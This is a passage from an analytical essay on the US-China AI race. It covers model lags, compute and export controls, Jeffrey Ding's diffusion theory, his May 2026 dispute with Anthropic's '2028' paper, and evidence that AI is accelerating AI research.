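| Epoch Capabilities Index, average gap (Mozilla) | September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro against the proprietary frontier (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |

The third row uses data from METR, an organization that estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For closed models, this length doubled every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that closed models could complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models could at the same moment. If the length doubled only once a year, the ratio for the same lag would be about 1.3. The same lag in months can therefore mean a large difference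 in ability when progress is fast.

Long-term comparisons are also difficult because each benchmark suits the models of a particular period. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider it a mistake to judge all past models on one set of benchmarks. They also think that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025, but that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue.

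All these lags are measured only on models that outsiders can test, so they exclude American laboratories' unreleased systems and Chinese models that are not open-weight. They also cannot distinguish original research from imitation. According to *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (Parekh, 2026), Chinese companies have trained their own models on the outputs of the best American ones, a practice known as distillation. Distillation can keep a company close behind the leaders without enabling it to overtake them.

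In 2019 Ding told the Future of Life Institute that China had nothing at the level of DeepMind or OpenAI. That finding no longer holds in its original form. Chinese laboratories now build models that come within a few months of the frontier, which they could not do without strong researchers of their own. The United States may still lead in discovering new methods, and it still has more highly cited papers at the top conferences.

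The weight Ding gave to data has aged worse. A quarter of his index depended on the number of mobile users, which matters little for these models because they train largely on text and code. If Parekh is right, some of the most useful training data for Chinese companies came from American models. Ding had begun to revise his view by 2020, when he told Wiblin and Harris that people often overstated the value of China's data advantage. He thought they were confusing the ability to monitor a population with the ability to make an economy more productive.

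### Investment

Private investment points to a much larger gap than the model tests do. Li and Yin cite a nearly twelvefold American lead in 2024, whereas Allison's figures for 2018 had Chinese start-ups ahead in venture capital. The two measures differ, but definitions alone cannot explain so large a reversal, which shows how risky it was to infer a lasting advantage from a year or two of funding.

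The ratio for 2024 probably overstates the difference in total spending, because it leaves out much Chinese state funding. Government guidance funds mix public and private capital, and Ding told the Future of Life Institute that there was little public information about their results. Private investment figures also leave out what established companies spend on their own facilities. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one Huawei data center cost $6.4 billion, which would not count as investment in a start-up. American technology companies also spend heavily on data centers, so including this spending would not necessarily narrow the gap. Spending totals also don't show how well companies use the money.

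### Compute

Hardware was China's weakest driver of AI development in 2018, and the country still trails most clearly in compute. To compare different chips, analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing a chip's peak number of operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this method but cautions that counting operations alone is not enough. The count leaves out memory and software, two weak points of Chinese chips, so it probably overstates their performance.

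Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could supply to computers. They inferred from Huawei's chip sales that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equal to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older 910B chips. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

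Cottier and Bye's 90 percent confidence interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Even at the top of that range, the American site is about eight times as large. But the largest site is a poor guide to a country's total, because China could spread its chips over more locations. Cottier and Bye thought two other Chinese data centers might match or slightly exceed Horinger, and estimated that by August Horinger had used only 11 percent of the 910C chips available for deployment.

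Production figures come closer to a national comparison. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, counting both the number of chips and their performance. Much of Huawei's difficulty lies in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. In a longer study, Epoch AI projected that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory would shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two advantages gives a total compute gap of about 200-fold in 2026 and about 100-fold in 2028. The 2026 gap is hard to reconcile with Somala and Bye's estimate unless Huawei is still using memory from earlier stocks.

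Figures for data centers in China and Huawei's chip production exclude the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented compute at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger and nearly equal to that of Colossus 2. Rented compute helps explain how Chinese laboratories can be only months behind with so much less hardware at home.

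Cottier and Bye blame Huawei's lag on US and allied export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Somala and Bye also found that the controls restrict Huawei's most important ways of expanding. But the controls cannot be the original cause, because China was already far behind in hardware in Ding's index, four years before Washington's broad controls of October 2022. Ding also told Wiblin and Harris that China had been trying to catch up in chips for about 40 years. The controls made an old weakness harder to fix and blocked the easiest remedy, buying Nvidia's best chips.

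The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. The estimate assumes that Chinese companies could buy and install all three million, and the Council presents it as an argument for keeping the export controls.

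Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models regularly and are beginning to train some. Training is harder because thousands of chips must work together for weeks. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

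China has an advantage in electricity, which Ding's hardware driver did not include. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of power generation that could help China narrow the gap. Abundant power makes it easier to tolerate inefficient chips, but it does not replace chips that Huawei cannot make. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, while its power capacity roughly doubles.

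Ding's judgment that hardware was China's main weakness has therefore held up, but the weakness has held back Chinese models less than the compute gap might suggest. It could hold them back more in future. Parekh writes that in November 2026 the US government and American laboratories acted at the same time against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation. He depicts the American lead at the frontier as growing to nine months, from between three and six. Raschka's figure of 93 days, from the following week, shows no such widening yet, though restrictions introduced in November could hardly have affected a model that Moonshot had already trained.

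## The ChinAI newsletter and the dispute over diffusion

In 2018, the year of his report, Ding started the *ChinAI Newsletter*, in which he translates Chinese writing about AI and comments on it. It reached issue 361 in mid-2026. Its premise, he explains in ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)*, is that anyone who wants to learn about China should read what smart Chinese people are reading and writing. In *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, Ding (2019) observed that Chinese outlets translated and analyzed major Western AI news within a day or two. English-speaking readers had no comparable access to the Chinese discussion.

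Much of what he translates comes from journalists and researchers, which partly makes up for the 2018 report's emphasis on government policy.

### What the translations add

In early 2025, many articles described hospitals, local governments and the military in China adopting DeepSeek's models. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*, issue 348, explains how they did it and why the boom was short. It mainly translates a review of 2025 by Yilun Liu for Leiphone, a Chinese technology news site. Buyers used "all-in-one machines" with a DeepSeek model already installed. Some machines ran only smaller models trained to imitate the full one, and owners found it hard to update the software without new hardware. Some buyers mainly wanted publicity, and many companies gave up because they lacked the skills to maintain the system. After four months, few machines were selling.

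Liu also describes misleading revenue claims by companies that rent out compute. Several cloud providers might share a project, and one that did 20 percent of the work would claim all the revenue to raise its stock price. This is a good reason to distrust announcements of adoption and company figures for compute. But Liu's review summarizes Leiphone's own reporting and doesn't count how many machines companies bought or abandoned. Ding also already held the view of China that the review supports when he chose it.

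In 2018, Ding claimed that people in China were discussing AI safety, citing mainly a book and a seminar. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, issue 351, gives more recent evidence. CAICT, a state research academy, has run an AI safety benchmark since April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part. In July 2025 it rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, classing two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". It also found that one Chinese model's rate of harmful output rose by 200 percent when testers tried to provoke it.

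The state body CAICT tests models, which goes well beyond discussing safety. However, it anonymizes most of its results, so the public cannot tell which companies have a problem. According to an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan that Ding's issue also links to, Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming, the deliberate search for ways to make a model misbehave. The American AI company Anthropic wrote in *2028* (2026), a policy paper that Ding soon attacked, that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

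Ding's readers picked the topic of issue 351 from a preview of ten articles that interested him. Translations chosen this way can show that something exists in China, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. Ding had read only half of CAICT's 40-page report when he wrote about it. He also corrected an earlier issue, in which he had wrongly concluded that CAICT's benchmark had become narrower.

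### From invention to adoption

Ding's 2018 index had no measure of adoption, but his later research focused on it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies shift power between countries slowly. These technologies, such as electricity, change the way many industries work.

An invention of this kind does little for a country's economy at first. Companies in many industries have to find uses for it, hire or train people who can adapt it, and reorganize their work around it. This takes many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones, and close ties between universities and companies help spread expertise. As adoption widens, productivity rises across the economy. A country that sustains this for decades can outgrow its rivals, even if the invention came from elsewhere. Kai-Fu Lee had also considered application more important than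 invention, but he expected this to favor China.

Ding (2023) presented this argument to the US Senate's intelligence committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. He drew on a paper he had published that year about China's "diffusion deficit", his term for being weaker at spreading technologies than at inventing them. The 2020 Global Innovation Index ranks countries on many indicators, which Ding divided into two groups, innovation and diffusion. Innovation included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. Diffusion included links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's rankings within each group.

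| Average world rank, 2020 | China | US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 | 20.3 |

The United States also ranks 15 places lower in diffusion than in innovation, so some of China's 33-place drop may come from the index itself, perhaps because smaller countries do well on the diffusion indicators. China's drop is still 18 places larger than America's. The result also depends on how Ding sorted the indicators, most of which measure the conditions for adoption rather than adoption itself.

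Ding's other evidence on skills was more specific to AI. In 2020–2021, China had 29 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, while the United States had 159. American academics and companies had also co-written more than twice as many AI papers as their Chinese counterparts.

Ding's main example of adoption is cloud computing, which companies need for many uses of AI. In 2018, American firms had an average cloud adoption rate of over 85 percent, more than double the Chinese rate. In May 2026, he wrote that Chinese businesses adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, without saying which year the figure was from. The ratio may be out of date, because American adoption had little room to grow after 2018 and substantial growth in China would have narrowed the gap.

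Ding acknowledged that China had spread some technologies very successfully, such as mobile payments and high-speed rail. He compared China's overall position to that of the Soviet Union in the 1970s, when observers overestimated Soviet technological power because of the country's strength in research.

He also told the senators that China was "years, not months" behind in large language models, quoting an article he had written with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao. That gap has since shrunk to months, so his case for a lasting American advantage depends more on diffusion than it did in 2023.

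### Who uses AI more

Other researchers now also see AI adoption as the main area of competition, but not all of them think China is weak at it. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen discusses his paper with Meg Rithmire, which calls China's AI strategy "diffusion-forward". The AI Plus policy fits that description, but a policy alone doesn't show that adoption has succeeded.

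*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares three surveys with contradictory results but does not give their sample sizes. The newsletter China Innovation Watch gives two later figures.

| Source and date | What it counts | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organizations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use at work, Greater China and North America | 56% | 57% |
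| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| China Innovation Watch, late 2025 | People using generative AI (all ages in China, working-age adults in the US) | 42.8% | 54.6% |

The SAS survey puts China well ahead in using AI, but the United States slightly ahead in fully implementing it. On one reading of CSIS's summary, McKinsey found that 25 percent of respondents in Greater China used AI only for work and 31 percent used it both at work and privately, compared with 15 and 42 percent in North America. These figures add up to the totals of 56 percent for Greater China and 57 percent for North America, so the McKinsey survey appears to count individual respondents, while the SAS survey counts organizations.

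The two counts of Chinese users are even harder to reconcile. CSIS calculates from Microsoft's percentage that China has about 150 million working-age users. China Innovation Watch's figure, only a month later, is four times as high, at 602 million people who had used generative AI in the six months to December 2025. The surveys must have used very different definitions of "use".

China Innovation Watch's figures do not establish its conclusion that China is behind the United States in the share of people using AI. CSIS's calculation implies that China has about 977 million people of working age. If all 602 million users were in that group, the share would be 62 percent, higher than the American share. China would be behind only if at least 69 million of its users were outside working age, which is possible but uncertain.

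Ding's theory concerns companies across many industries, so the SAS and McKinsey surveys are more relevant. Neither shows China lagging in AI adoption as it does in cloud computing. But the surveys reveal little about how much companies use the technology. A company that bought an all-in-one machine and barely used it could still have reported using AI.

Industrial robots fit Ding's argument less well. He told the Senate that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt them, but by 2024 China had more than 2 million factory robots in operation, compared with about 394,000 in the United States. China has many more factory workers, so its lead per worker would be much smaller, if it has one.

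Usage data from 2026 mostly measures the popularity of Chinese models. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026) reports that in the first two weeks of March, developers processed more text with Chinese models than with American ones on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that developers had derived more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen.

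Many of these users are outside China, such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service. On Ding's theory, an American company that makes good use of a Chinese model adds to American diffusion. He cited an estimate that 93 percent of the productivity gains from technology in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad. Luong says China benefits too, because wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. That would mainly strengthen China's ability to innovate, which Ding already considers stronger than its ability to diffuse technology.

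### The dispute of May 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *2028* on May 14, 2026. The company expects transformative AI by 2028 and considers compute the most important ingredient. Developers need compute to train models, serve customers, and run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute will compound into a lasting lead as AI takes over more of this research.

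Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have talented researchers but stay close to American ones only because they smuggle chips, use data centers abroad and train on the outputs of American models. If the United States and its allies stop this, they may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the paper's other scenario, they fail to act, Chinese models stay a few months behind, and China gains the advantage by adopting AI faster. Anthropic also warns that a government could deploy new military capabilities "in weeks, not years". The company competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the policies it recommends, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

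Ding replied on May 26 in issue 360 of ChinAI, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He first disputed the timeline. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. Ding said he had been hearing since 2017 that such systems were two years away. That history is a reason to be cautious about exact dates, but a forecast can be off by a year and still be roughly right.

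Much of the disagreement about policy comes from different expectations about how soon AI will affect national power. Ding thinks it may take ten years or more. Over that period, export controls could push China to develop its own advanced chips and lead suppliers to reorganize beyond America's reach. If the contest will be over by 2028, those drawbacks hardly matter.

Ding disputed the claim about "weeks" by citing his historical research, which found that more than ten general-purpose technologies spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and its main effects were in communications, transport and logistics. Anthropic had relied on the war in Ukraine, where the development cycle for weapons has shrunk to weeks. Ding answered that there was much evidence of hype about AI in drones.

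Ding's military argument is weaker than his economic one. In 2023 he told the Senate that his distinction between innovation and diffusion mattered less for military power, where putting innovation first could be right. But he also pointed out that being first to field a system is very different from adopting it throughout a military.

On adoption, Ding cited the cloud computing figure to dispute the idea that China would get more out of models of equal quality. He also cited his own forthcoming study, which finds that China lags significantly behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and personnel between civilian industry and the military. Anthropic had described faster Chinese adoption as a possibility, which doesn't require China to be ahead today. But the cloud figure is old and the AI surveys contradict one another, so neither side has shown which country would adopt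 new models faster.

Ding's last main objection was that Anthropic considers only two futures, an American-led world and one in which authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI. He compared this to the earlier belief that the internet would spread democracy. He also doubted that the world would divide into separate American and Chinese systems, since the American company Perplexity already offered its subscribers a model from Moonshot. Anthropic calls its scenarios hypothetical, but it bases its recommendations on them and leaves out plausible alternatives, such as one in which the United States has a two-year lead in models but gains little from it because adoption is slow everywhere.

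Some of his shorter replies are weaker. He conceded that there was "some validity" to the worry that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws could give the government early access to a powerful hacking model. On distillation, he questioned whether a company that had paid $1.5 billion to settle claims of book piracy was the right one to complain, which has no bearing on whether Chinese laboratories depend on distillation.

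### AI that speeds its own development

A reader who admired Ding's book commented under issue 360 that Ding had not taken seriously the possibility of rapid, self-reinforcing progress in AI. This is the most serious challenge to his argument. AI can do some of the research that improves AI, and it may also help companies adopt it, for example by writing the software they need, whereas electricity could not design better generators or plan the reorganization of a factory. If so, the history of earlier technologies may be a poor guide to AI.

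The evidence that AI speeds up AI research has become much stronger since May. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated each was. In August, Claude led about 26 percent of the measured work, up from less than 1 percent in February, but did none of it entirely on its own. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised.

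Anthropic's own models did the grading, and a share of tasks does not measure speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses speed more directly. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. They tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

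The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks full self-improvement could be less than a year away on a simple extrapolation. But he accepts that public models alone could support a different interpretation, with one jump in spring 2026 and otherwise no change in pace.

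If the frontier moves twice as fast, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag represents as much progress as a six-month lag did before. At 1.4 times the earlier pace, it represents as much as a lag of a little over four months did. However, a Chinese laboratory can stay 93 days behind an accelerating leader only by accelerating too. Anthropic itself writes that Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their research, so the United States may not be the only country to benefit from automated research.

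Evidence on the use of AI outside the laboratories favors Ding. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers. It matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, recorded 180 percent more code changes. They worked on 50 percent more projects but completed only 30 percent more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps did not.

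Demirer and colleagues explain this by bottlenecks in human work, such as reviewing code. In their model, each stage of production combines what comes from the previous stage, *A*, with human effort, *H*. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for human effort. If both inputs have equal weight, for illustration, output is

(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

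Suppose *A* and *H* both start at 1. Doubling *A* raises output by 21 percent, and even an unlimited amount of *A* raises it by only 26 percent. Output can grow much further only if people become more productive at their part of the work or AI takes it over.

That could happen. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent, a third of the combined effect of all the tools, and later models may need less human review. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of what an AI laboratory writes for its research. Its results are therefore compatible with METR's. A laboratory can reorganize around its own models much faster than thousands of ordinary companies can.

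Ding had anticipated part of this reply. In issue 360 he described an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and their main job became designing the environment in which the AI agents worked. If three specialists at a leading AI company had to change their work that much, he argued, an entire economy or military would need far longer to adapt.

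But some uses of AI don't require an entire economy or military to change. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws. According to Anthropic, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Ding took this as a sign that many of their systems had already been fairly secure. The case still shows that an expert team can put a new model to use within weeks, and a team of hackers could do the same.
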